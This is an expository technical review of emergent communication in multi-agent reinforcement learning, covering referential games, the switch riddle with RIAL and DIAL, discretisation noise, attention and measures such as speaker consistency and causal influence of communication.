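# Emergent communication in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what messages encode, how they survive noise, and how attention keeps them compact

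## How agents learn to send messages, and the ideas needed to study them

Emergent communication is signalling that artificial agents learn from reward alone, without a designer setting the meanings in advance. An agent is a program, usually a neural network, that receives observations and chooses actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the program by trial and error so that actions that led to reward become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared environment. To study emergent communication, researchers add a channel through which the agents can signal to one another, and the signals may or may not acquire meaning during training.

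Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, trace the study of emergent communication to evolutionary linguistics, where researchers used simulations to study how language could have evolved. Researchers began using deep neural networks in this work around 2016. Zaiem and Bennequin (2019), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between studying whether messages help agents perform a task, such as flying a fleet of drones, and studying what sort of language a task produces. Bailey and colleagues argue that large language models are of little help in studying language this way because they have already absorbed the structure of human language from their training text.

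### Two agents and four sectors

In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained two simulated robots, an aerial observer and a ground vehicle, on a task of this kind. Suppose a goal is equally likely to lie in the north-east, north-west, south-east or south-west sector. The observer can see which sector holds the goal but cannot go there. The vehicle can drive there but cannot sense the goal until it is very close. Both receive a reward of 1 if the vehicle arrives in time. If there is time to try only one sector, a vehicle without messages succeeds a quarter of the time. If the observer can send one of four symbols, A, B, C or D, the symbols have no built-in link to the sectors. For them to help, the two agents must develop a protocol, the rule by which senders turn what they know into messages and receivers turn messages into behaviour.

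The standard model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the present actions. "Partially observable" means that no agent sees the whole state, and "decentralised" that each agent chooses for itself from what it does see. In the version that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, set out, the model has these parts:

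- a state $s$, here the goal's position together with the vehicle's position and heading;
- a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which lists what each of the $n$ agents does;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of each next state, here the physics of driving;
- an observation function $O(s, i)$, which fixes what agent $i$ sees: the goal's sector for the observer, its own sensors for the vehicle;
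- a reward $R(s, a)$ that all agents share, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The agents try to maximise the expected value of $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Communication enters as something extra for each agent to choose:

$$m_i = f_i(o_i, h_i), \qquad c_i = g_i(\{m_j\}), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i(o_i, c_i).$$

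Agent $i$ forms a message $m_i$ from its observation $o_i$ and its memory $h_i$. It uses a function $g_i$ to combine the messages it receives into a summary $c_i$, and draws its action from a policy $\pi_i$ that depends on $o_i$ and $c_i$. The function $g_i$ passes the message along unchanged if there is only one sender, but with many senders it might average the messages, concatenate them or give them different weights.

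Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add a condition that most later work shares, which is that a message affects the environment and the reward only through the actions of the agents that observe it. They also point out that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each sees only part of the state. If the vehicle could see the goal, the observer's symbols would be useless. An experiment with two simulated e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, supports this. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a one-bit signal evolved in most runs when it carried something the partner could not learn otherwise, and disappeared when the same information was available through another channel. With only three runs for each main condition, the experiment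 cannot reliably show how often signals arise, but the differences between conditions were large and consistent.

### The referential game

The four-sector task is hard to analyse because a failure may come from either the steering or the message. Most researchers therefore remove the movement. In a referential game, a sender sees an object and sends a message, and a receiver must pick that object from a set of candidates. The philosopher David Lewis described signalling games of this type in 1969. In a typical game that Zaiem and Bennequin describe, the program draws two photographs at random and marks one as the target. The sender sees both, knows which is the target, and chooses one symbol from a vocabulary of $K$ symbols. The receiver sees both photographs and the symbol and answers "left" or "right". Both agents get a positive reward if the receiver picks the target, and zero otherwise.

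Bailey and colleagues report games with anywhere from zero to thousands of wrong candidates. The number matters because the sender needs to convey only what distinguishes the target from the alternatives. For example, "animal" is enough to tell a cat from a lorry. In the related reconstruction game, the receiver has no candidates and must rebuild a description of the object from the message. The sender and receiver then work like an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and restores it, except that the code is a string of symbols.

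The four-sector task becomes a referential game if the vehicle just names a sector. The score then measures communication directly, because the vehicle can succeed only through the message. The simplification also removes timing, movement and any chance to learn the answer by looking. Bailey and colleagues warn that the field relies heavily on small models and simple environments, which may limit how far its conclusions generalize.

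### Why learning to talk is hard

Four symbols and four sectors give the observer $4^4 = 256$ ways to assign a symbol to each sector, and give the vehicle 256 ways to assign a sector to each symbol. Of the 65,536 combinations, 24 bring the vehicle to the goal every time, and neither agent can find one of them alone. Suppose the observer finds a perfect code, with a different symbol for each sector, while the vehicle still reacts to symbols arbitrarily. Averaged over all the vehicle's possible rules, the pair succeeds a quarter of the time, the same as if the observer had sent nothing. The observer gets no extra reward for its good code and may well drop it. Foerster and colleagues point out that reward arrives only when sending and interpreting fit together, and that random exploration seldom produces both at once. Longer tasks have vastly more combinations to search, because a protocol maps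 whole histories of observations and actions to sequences of messages.

The receiver has no reason to let the symbols affect its driving until they carry some information, and the sender has no reason to make them informative until they affect the receiver's driving. Researchers call this the joint exploration problem. A slight accidental regularity in the symbols often fails to break the deadlock, even though it gives the receiver something to learn from. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) explains that if the task has one best policy without messages, the receiver should ignore messages that are close to random.

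A variant of the four-sector example illustrates their argument. Suppose the goal lies in the north-east 40% of the time and in each other sector 20% of the time. A vehicle without messages should always drive north-east. Now suppose the observer has partly learned a code, and sends the right symbol with probability $p$ and each wrong one with probability $(1-p)/3$. When the symbol for south-west arrives, driving south-west is better than driving north-east only if $0.2p$ exceeds $0.4(1-p)/3$, which requires $p$ above 0.4. A random observer starts at 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.4, the vehicle does best to ignore every message, so the observer's progress brings no extra reward. Trainers often give agents a small bonus for randomness to keep them exploring, which makes the problem worse on a message channel by pulling the sender back towards random messages.

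Eccles and colleagues measured how bad this can be. Their sender saw a picture of a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols. The receiver saw a different digit and had to give the sum of the two. The agents learned separately, each from the shared reward alone. Their average reward never rose above 0.2 in any of 50 runs, and it ended at 0.1, which is what a receiver earns if it knows its own digit and guesses the other. The same agents solved the task almost perfectly once the experimenters changed the training, so the networks were capable of it (the change is easier to describe with the measures of information below).

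Reinforcement learning itself adds two obstacles. The agents all learn at the same time, so each one's environment keeps changing. And when a team reward is rare and depends on many actions, a sender gets little information about which of its messages helped. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) gives this as the reason learned protocols often need a large amount of experience.

### Continuous and discrete messages

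A continuous message is a vector, a list of real numbers such as (0.31, −1.20, 0.07). A discrete message is a symbol from a finite vocabulary, like the observer's A to D, or a string of such symbols.

The choice between continuous messages and symbols greatly affects training. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the error would change if each number in the network changed slightly. The training procedure uses them to shift each number so as to reduce the error. A continuous message is part of this computation, so if the vehicle would have steered better on 0.35 than on 0.31, the gradient carries the correction back through the channel into the observer's network. With symbols, the observer's network gives each symbol a score and sends the highest-scoring one. A small change in the scores usually leaves the chosen symbol the same, and a larger one switches it abruptly.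 The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so no correction reaches the observer's network.

Bailey and colleagues find two remedies in almost all the studies they review. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, treats the symbol as an ordinary action and makes it more or less likely according to the reward that follows. The straight-through Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise to each symbol's score and sends the symbol with the highest total, but computes the gradient as if the sender had sent a smooth blend of all the symbols.

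A vector of sixteen numbers, at the usual 32 bits each, takes 512 bits to send, while one symbol out of four takes 2 bits. Real networks carry discrete data at limited rates, and Chen and colleagues observe that most early methods ignored this. They add that vectors are hard for people to interpret.

One of the two methods from Foerster's group let agents exchange real-valued messages during training, so that gradients could flow from receiver to sender, and converted the messages to discrete ones afterwards. This is a case of centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents share information while they learn, but afterwards each acts alone on its own observations and the messages it receives. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes this as the most common arrangement in multi-agent reinforcement learning; the alternatives are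 to centralise both phases or neither. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents may share anything during training that they will lack later, including network parameters and each other's policies.

The shared part is often a critic, a network that estimates future reward. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent draws its action from a policy that depends on its own observation, $a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$, while the critic may compute $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ from the full state and all agents' actions. In the four-sector example, the critic could receive both the goal's sector and the vehicle's position. The designer discards the critic after training.

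Foerster and colleagues concede that not every real problem allows such a training phase, but it is possible for a team of robots that learns in a simulator. Eccles and colleagues make the deeper objection that gradients that cross the channel in effect turn several agents into one. A protocol learned this way shows that two halves of a joint system can coordinate over a narrow link, but it is weaker evidence that two separate learners could have learned to understand each other. Comparing results in this field therefore requires checking whether each experiment tested a joint system or separate learners.

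### Measuring what a message carries

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x),$$

and the unit is the bit. Four equally likely sectors have an entropy of $4 \times \tfrac14 \times 2 = 2$ bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions it takes to find the goal: north or south, east or west? (Many papers use natural logarithms instead, so that 2 bits become about 1.39 "nats".)

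Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a message $M$ and a sector $S$ it is

$$I(M; S) = H(M) - H(M \mid S),$$

the entropy of the message minus the entropy that remains once one knows the sector. Different observers score as follows.

| What the observer sends | $H(M)$ | $H(M \mid S)$ | $I(M;S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different symbol for each sector | 2 | 0 | 2 |
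| One symbol for north, another for south | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The right symbol 70% of the time, each wrong one 10% | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| A random symbol | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The same symbol every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random observer uses its whole vocabulary and conveys nothing, so using many different messages is not evidence of communication. The 70% observer is right most of the time but still loses about two-thirds of the information.

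Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are the same and grows as they become more different. Before a message arrives, the best estimate gives each sector a probability of $\tfrac14$ of containing the goal. If the message names the sector, the probability becomes 1 for that sector and 0 for the others, and the divergence of the new estimate from the old is $\log_2(1/\tfrac14) = 2$ bits. If the message is always the same, the estimate does not change and the divergence is 0. The order of $P$ and $Q$ matters, because swapping them in the first case puts a division by zero in the sum and makes the divergence infinite. The mutual information between message and sector is this divergence averaged over the messages.

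The same formula also applies to behaviour. Let $P$ be the vehicle's choice of direction when it receives the messages and $Q$ its choice when it does not. If the vehicle ignores a perfect code, the divergence is 0, even though the code carries 2 bits. Researchers therefore distinguish positive signalling, where a sender's messages depend statistically on what it sees or does, from positive listening, where a receiver behaves differently because of the message.

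Eccles's group turned both ideas into extra training objectives. They rewarded the sender for high entropy in its messages overall and low entropy in any particular situation. Maximising the mutual information between message and situation led to poor solutions, perhaps because the gradient becomes infinite as the situation comes to fully determine the message. So they aimed for an intermediate entropy in each situation, typically half of the maximum, or 1 bit for four symbols. They rewarded the receiver for a gap between its policy with the messages and a prediction of that policy without them. Training was steadier when they measured this gap by summing absolute differences rather than by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

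On the digit task, the share of successful runs rose from 0% to 88% with the listening objective, 98% with the signalling objective and 100% with both. Each objective only gets one agent to use the channel, so that the other has something to learn from, and neither involves adding digits. Rewarding the sender for influence over the receiver left the share at 0%. The proposed explanation is that a sender can maximise its influence on a fixed receiver while ignoring its own digit.

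In a longer game, one agent could find treasure in a set of tunnels and the other could collect it. The two objectives raised the share of good runs from 28% to 94%, but many pairs learned a crude protocol in which the finder reported on only one tunnel and the collector had to search the rest.

### Attention

Once a receiver has several senders, it has to decide how much each message should count. Attention is a learned weighted average that does this. In the multi-agent version, which Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, outlines, each sender transmits a key, a vector that indicates what its message is about, along with the message itself, the value. The receiver forms a query, a vector that indicates what it needs. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017):

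$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

A receiver with query $q$ multiplies $q$ with each key $k_j$ component by component, adds up the products, and divides the sum by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in each key. This gives a match score $s_j$ for each message. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, $\alpha_j = e^{s_j} / \sum_r e^{s_r}$, and the receiver then adds up the messages, each multiplied by its weight.

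Suppose three observers send messages and their match scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the messages were estimates of the distance to the goal, say 10, 20 and 30 metres, the receiver's weighted average would be about 14.2 metres.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that if the components of queries and keys are independent with mean zero and variance one, the sum of $d_k$ products has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d_k}$, so scores vary more as keys get longer. With keys of length 64, the scores 2, 1 and 0 would have been 16, 8 and 0 before the division, and softmax would have put more than 0.999 of the weight on one message. The weights would then hardly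 respond to changes in the scores, and learning would stall.

Attention alone does not shorten communication. The message with weight 0.09 took as many bits to send as the one with weight 0.67. Softmax never assigns a weight of exactly zero, and the weights add up to one even if all three messages are useless. Attention also requires extra computation, which Wittner considers its main drawback. If every agent scores every other, 10 agents need 90 scores at each step and 100 agents need 9,900.

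Ten years of experiments with these tools bear on three questions. The first is what learned messages encode. A good task score doesn't settle this, and people need to know it to check or trust a protocol. The second is how noise affects messages. *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most methods assume a channel that is instant, reliable and unlimited, though real links rarely are. The third is how agents keep their messages compact when a link allows only a few bits per decision and they must leave something out.

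## The switch riddle: learning a protocol through a noisy training channel

Foerster's group based one of its first tests on an old puzzle. A warden puts a hundred prisoners in isolated cells and each day takes one of them, chosen at random, to a room that contains only a light with a switch. The prisoner may flip the switch, and may also announce that everyone has visited the room. If the announcement is true, all the prisoners go free, and if it is false, they are all executed. They can agree on a plan beforehand, but after that they can communicate only through the light.

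Foerster and colleagues reduced the puzzle to three prisoners over 6 days or four prisoners over 10 days. The agent in the room sees how the last visitor left the light, sets it for the next one, and chooses whether to announce. The team receives 1 for a true announcement, −1 for a false one and 0 if nobody announces in time. Each day an agent is outside the room, sees the light on or sees it off, so after $t$ days it may have any of $3^t$ histories, with four possible responses to each. For four prisoners over 10 days, Foerster and colleagues count $4^{354288}$ joint policies, which is far too many to search.

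A team can score fairly well on the switch riddle without communicating. Three prisoners have all visited by day six in 74% of games, so an all-knowing "oracle" team would average 0.74. A team that always announces on day six, without looking at anything, would average 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, because a wrong announcement scores −1. Published scores are fractions of the oracle score, so this team would score 65%.

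### RIAL and DIAL

Both training methods use Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward from each available action (its Q-value) and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Here the network also has a memory, so its estimates can depend on what happened on earlier days.

Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL) treats a message as an action. The network gives each move and each message a Q-value, and the agent picks the move and the message with the highest values, except for a random choice 5% of the time. Training then shifts the chosen message's Q-value towards the reward that followed. Q-learning normally also retrains on stored past games, but Foerster and colleagues had to turn this off because the partners' behaviour had changed since those games.

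RIAL gives the sender no information about what the receiver did with a message. Foerster and colleagues illustrate this with a toy game. Agent 1 sees a random bit $s_1$ and sends a one-bit message. Agent 2 sees its own random bit $s_2$ and chooses an action $a_2$, also 0 or 1. The reward is $(-1)^{s_1+s_2+a_2}$. Until the agents have a protocol, either message leads to +1 and −1 equally often. The sender correctly estimates the value of both messages as zero, so it has no error to learn from.

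Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL) connects the sender's output directly to the receiver's input during training and lets a real number pass between them. If $L$ is the squared error in the receiver's Q-value, $m$ the number the sender's network produces, $\hat m$ the number the receiver gets and $\theta$ the sender's weights, then the sender learns from

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat m}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat m}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}.$$

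In the toy game, the gradients no longer cancel. Suppose that, because of its starting weights, agent 2's network happens to value action 0 slightly more when $s_2 = 0$ and the message is high. If $s_1 = 0$, that action earns +1, more than the network predicted, and the gradient pushes the message up. If $s_1 = 1$, the action earns −1 and the gradient pushes the message down. The sender therefore starts to send high numbers when $s_1 = 0$ and low numbers when $s_1 = 1$.

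With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 epochs (rounds of training), whether the agents shared one network or each learned its own. DIAL with a shared network was fastest. Foerster and colleagues extracted DIAL's protocol from 1,000 sampled games. From day two onwards, "off" means that one prisoner has visited and "on" means that two have. The prisoner who visits on day two turns the light off if they also visited on day one, and on otherwise. After that, returning prisoners leave the light alone, while a newcomer turns it on if it is off and makes the announcement if it is on. This protocol does as well as full knowledge would, because the third prisoner to visit always announces at once.

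With four prisoners, DIAL with a shared network again did best, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents without a channel. A reviewer of the paper by Foerster and colleagues objected that DIAL now missed the optimum even after about 50,000 epochs, which suggested to the reviewer that the method scales badly. It may, but the optimum here was the oracle's score, which no protocol can match because a newcomer may be the second, third or fourth prisoner to visit, and a light with two positions cannot distinguish three cases. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from the channel, though the experiment does not show how much.

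The other two games use MNIST images of handwritten digits. In the colour-digit game, two agents each see a red or green digit, exchange one bit and then choose between two actions. Knowing whether the partner's digit is odd or even is worth twice as much as knowing its colour, so the agents should use their bit to send parity. In the multi-step game the digits are grey, and each agent must name the other's digit after four one-bit messages. Identifying one of ten digits takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so four are enough if the agents learn to encode the digit across the messages.

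DIAL clearly beat the other methods on both games and reached the optimum on the multi-step one, where its agents learned a binary code for the digits. RIAL learned nothing on the multi-step game and got stuck on poor solutions in the colour-digit game. However, when Chauhan and Bera reran both learners in 2026 at an equal 2 bits per decision, RIAL solved the four-sector task as well as DIAL did.

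### Why noise makes messages discrete

DIAL trains on real numbers, but the finished agents may send only bits. A sender could learn to use 0.31 for one meaning and 0.35 for another, and rounding would then destroy the difference. To prevent this, Foerster and colleagues put a discretise/regularise unit in the channel:

$$\hat m = \begin{cases} \mathrm{logistic}(m + \varepsilon), \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2) & \text{in training} \\ 1 \text{ if } m > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 & \text{in execution.} \end{cases}$$

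The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 2$, the setting in most of the experiments, has the following effect:

| Sender's output $m$ | Chance that noise flips its sign | What the receiver gets about two-thirds of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.18 to 0.92 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.50 to 0.98 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.88 to 0.998 |
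| 6 | 0.1% | 0.98 to 0.9997 |

If a sender uses 0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no", noise flips the sign of its message 40% of the time. Training on the receiver's errors pushes the sender towards larger values, such as 6 and −6, where the noise hardly matters because the logistic function is almost flat. The receiver gets numbers very close to 1 and 0 during training, so switching to real bits afterwards changes little. In the switch riddle, the sender's outputs clustered around zero when Foerster and colleagues trained without noise, and split into two separate groups when they trained with it.

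The noise also limits how much information a sender can transmit. The usable part of the logistic function is about 10 units wide. If the receiver needs two values to be six standard deviations apart to distinguish them reliably, the gap must be 12 units at $\sigma = 2$, which is wider than the whole usable range. The sender can then use only one value near each end, and the channel carries about one bit. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the gap is 3 units, so four values fit and the channel can carry two bits instead of the intended one.

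Foerster and colleagues tested five noise levels from 0 to 2 on the multi-step digit game, with one to four messages and three runs per setting. They compared the agents' training score with their score when messages were restricted to discrete bits. Without noise, the agents always scored worse with discrete bits. With $\sigma = 0.5$, they kept about 70% of their training score if they had one message, but lost nothing if they had four. One bit can't distinguish ten digits, so agents with one message gained by packing extra information into the continuous value they sent during training. Agents with four messages didn't need to, because four bits are enough. With enough noise, the agents kept their score however many messages they had. The right amount of noise thus depends on how many bits the agents can send relative to what the task needs, which a designer may not know in advance.

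All this noise exists only in training. Channels that corrupt messages in use are a different problem, which later experiments address.

### Other ways to train through a discrete choice

The straight-through estimator sends an actual bit from the start of training, 1 if the sender's output $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In the backward pass, it treats this step as $\hat m = x$, so the gradient passes through unchanged.

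Gumbel-softmax replaces a random choice among symbols with a smooth approximation. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of each symbol, divides the totals by a temperature $\tau$ and applies softmax. For a single bit with probability $\mathrm{logistic}(x)$ of being 1, this simplifies to

$$\hat m = \mathrm{logistic}\!\left(\frac{x + g_1 - g_2}{\tau}\right),$$

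where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two Gumbel numbers. Their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so at temperature 1 this is almost the same as DIAL's unit with $\sigma = 2$. Lower temperatures bring the output closer to a real bit. If $x + g_1 - g_2$ is 1, the receiver gets 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.99995 at temperature 0.1. The price, according to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), is that the gradient varies more from one sample to the next.

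The straight-through Gumbel-softmax method, described earlier, combines these two ideas, and DIAL's unit also has a straight-through version. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) explains that straight-through methods leave the forward computation unchanged but produce a somewhat wrong gradient. DIAL's original unit gives an exact gradient, but for a channel that the agents will not use after training.

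Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared five versions inside DIAL, with five runs of each. In their number game, every agent receives a number, broadcasts one message and then judges whether all the agents got the same number. The team earns a point for each correct judgement. They ran it with five agents and 256 possible numbers, and again with ten agents, two possible numbers and a 50% chance that the channel flips one bit of a message. In a third task, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target and a listener must move there. The average scores at the end of training were:

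| Method | 256 numbers (maximum 5) | Flipped bits (maximum 10) | Landmarks (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL's unit | 4.60 | 9.90 | −22.3 |
| Straight-through | 4.97 | 5.14 | −32.2 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 4.59 | 9.89 | −21.5 |
| DIAL's unit, straight-through | 4.67 | 9.91 | −30.0 |
| Gumbel-softmax, straight-through | 4.76 | 9.84 | −24.2 |

The plain straight-through estimator was the best method on one task and the worst on the other two. On the 256 numbers, it came close to the maximum after 5,000 training iterations, whereas the noisy methods only began to improve after 15,000. Noise masks small outputs, so a sender must learn to produce large ones before it can communicate. But when the channel flipped bits, the straight-through agents sent the same message for both numbers and scored about as well as guessing.

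A yes-or-no message needs three bits to survive one flipped bit. If 111 means "yes" and 000 means "no", for instance, the receiver can go by the majority. Agents trained with noise learned messages that mostly stayed distinct after a flip, and with DIAL's unit the messages always did. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that training noise helps the sender explore different codes, which fits the results, though they did not test it separately. The landmark scores varied so much between runs, with standard deviations of 4.5 to 9.4, that five runs are too few to rank the methods on that task.

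Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023) tested more tasks in a follow-up, *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning*, and concluded that the straight-through version of DIAL's unit was the only method that never failed. That conclusion is generous, because the method scored −30.0 on the landmarks task and did well there only after they replaced Q-learning with a stronger algorithm that uses a centralised critic.

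A newer alternative avoids the biased gradient. The sender adds random noise to a real number before rounding it to a symbol, and the receiver uses a matching random step to undo the rounding. The discrete channel then behaves like a continuous one with a little noise, so ordinary gradients can pass through it. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) builds on this method and adds a penalty for message length.

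### What the scores leave unmeasured

The DIAL agents did better than agents without a channel, so they must have made some use of it, but it is harder to tell how. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calls reward a coarse measure for this reason. When agents act as well as communicate, one training method may score higher than another because it taught better actions rather than better messages. In the four-prisoner riddle, DIAL's agents might have had a better code than RIAL's, or they might just have judged better when to risk an announcement. Foerster and colleagues published no protocol for that game.

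The protocol extracted for three prisoners shows both how prisoners set the light and what a newcomer does on finding it on or off. For the digits, Foerster and colleagues plotted only which bits a sender emits for each digit. Lowe and colleagues point out that such plots usually test positive signalling but not positive listening. In the multi-step game, the score provides evidence of listening, because an agent that ignores its partner's messages can name the partner's digit only one time in ten. The four-prisoner riddle has no such check. Foerster and colleagues could have tested listening directly by flipping the light mid-game and counting how often the next visitor's decision changed, but they did not.

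## Matrix games: messages that predict actions but change nothing

Lowe and colleagues designed games small enough to test directly whether a message changes its receiver's behaviour. Two agents each choose one of 2, 4 or 8 actions, depending on the game, and each agent has a payoff matrix that gives its reward for every combination of choices. Before choosing, each agent sends one symbol, from a vocabulary of 4 symbols in the 2×2 games, 6 in the 4×4 games and 10 in the 8×8 games. The agent that sends first is picked at random, and the second sees the first symbol before sending its own. Then both act at the same time. Sending a message doesn't reduce an agent's reward, the agents' interests only partly overlap, and neither agent remembers earlier rounds.

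Both agents see both payoff matrices, so neither has private information to share, like the goal's sector in the four-sector task. An agent could only tell its partner what it intends to do.

Lowe and colleagues first kept the payoffs fixed. In Battle of the Sexes, the rewards are 2 and 1 if both agents go to the opera, 1 and 2 if both go to the fight, and zero if they split up. Announcing a choice would help two strangers coordinate, but the trained agents never learned to do so. They settled on one venue and earned an average reward of 1.5 per agent, the highest possible. When the payoffs never change, each agent can learn the other's habits without messages.

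They then drew new values for every payoff each round from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. This makes the partner's choice harder to guess and should give the agents a reason to announce their intentions.

Each agent was a small network whose hidden layers fed three outputs: an action, a message, and an estimate $V(o)$ of the expected reward for observation $o$. The agents trained with REINFORCE, which compared each reward with the baseline $V(o)$, and received a small bonus for randomness. Lowe and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents for most settings and tested each pair on 1,000 games.

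### Five measures

Several groups had already proposed ways to measure communication. Speaker consistency (SC) is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\ln\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

The probability $p(a,m)$ is the share of test games in which the agent sent $m$ and then did $a$. The logarithm is natural, so one bit equals $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so with two actions SC cannot exceed 0.693. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) uses the entropy limit to put scores on a common scale. SC measures only signalling, because the formula does not include the receiver.

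Context independence (CI) tests whether each concept has a symbol of its own. For each concept $c$ in a list $C$, let $m^c$ be the symbol that most strongly indicates it, the $m$ with the highest $p(c \mid m)$. Then

$$CI = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c} p(m^c \mid c)\; p(c \mid m^c).$$

If the concepts are the four sectors, a code with one symbol per sector has a context independence of 1. An observer that alternates between two symbols for north-east scores only 0.5 on that sector, although both symbols are unambiguous, so context independence penalises synonyms, while speaker consistency does not. Context independence also measures only signalling, as do scores of message structure such as topographic similarity, which compares distances among meanings with distances among messages.

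The third measure is the entropy of a sender's messages for a given input. Low entropy means that the sender nearly always sends the same symbol for that input. But an agent that always sends A, regardless of its input, has the lowest possible entropy, so this measure does not establish signalling or listening.

Instantaneous coordination (IC) uses the SC formula but pairs one agent's message with the *other* agent's action. It is meant to detect listening but can miss it completely. Suppose agent 2 sends A or B equally often. In half of the games, the payoffs lead agent 1 to play left 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. In the other half, the payoffs reverse these probabilities. Agent 1 responds strongly to the message in every game, but over all games it plays left half the time after either symbol, so IC is zero.

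IC can also indicate listening where there is none. Lowe and colleagues list it as sufficient evidence of listening, but that holds only if the two agents have no information in common that varies from game to game. If two cars both see a traffic light, and one sends A on red while the other brakes on red, IC is high even if the second car cannot receive messages.

The causal influence of communication (CIC), which Lowe and colleagues recommend, works within one game at a time and tries out the messages instead of just recording them. For a receiver, agent 1, and a sender, agent 2, the steps are:

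1. Generate a game and the agents' observations $o_1$ and $o_2$.
2. Read off the sender's probability of each possible message, $p(m_j) = \pi_2(m_j \mid o_2)$.
3. Give the receiver each message in turn, with everything else unchanged, and read off its action probabilities, $p(a \mid m_j) = \pi_1(a \mid o_1, m_j)$.
4. Multiply the two to get $p(a, m_j)$, and sum over the messages to get $p(a)$.
5. Compute the mutual information from these probabilities, with the SC formula.
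6. Repeat for many games and average the results.

In the example, CIC is 0.37 in both kinds of game, so the average is also 0.37. If agent 1 played left 90% of the time after either symbol, then $p(a, m_j)$ would equal $p(a)\,p(m_j)$, so every logarithm would be zero and CIC would be zero too.

### Signalling without listening

With random payoffs, the trained agents seemed to communicate. Lowe and colleagues compared their messages with random ones:

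| Measure | 2×2, learned / random | 4×4, learned / random | 8×8, learned / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency | 0.187 / 0.001 | 0.476 / 0.008 | 0.541 / 0.016 |
| Context independence | 0.408 / 0.137 | 0.369 / 0.057 | 0.182 / 0.021 |
| Message entropy | 1.116 / 1.386 | 0.934 / 1.789 | 0.855 / 2.298 |

All three measures suggested that the agents had a communication protocol. A plot of one pair's behaviour also showed an agent clearly signalling its next action, and many papers on emergent communication offer this kind of evidence.

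Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs under three changed conditions. In the first, they scrambled the channel by replacing every message with a random symbol before the receiver saw it. In the second, each agent had separate networks for actions and messages. In the third, the output layer for messages kept its random starting weights. The table shows the consistency between each agent's action and the message it sent, before any scrambling.

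| Training condition | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Untrained message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate message network | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

No protocol could have developed through a scrambled channel, but the agents' messages predicted their actions as well as with the normal channel. The normal channel did not increase their reward either. In 2×2 games the average reward was between 1.39 and 1.43 under all four conditions, and the differences in the larger games were also within the margin of error.

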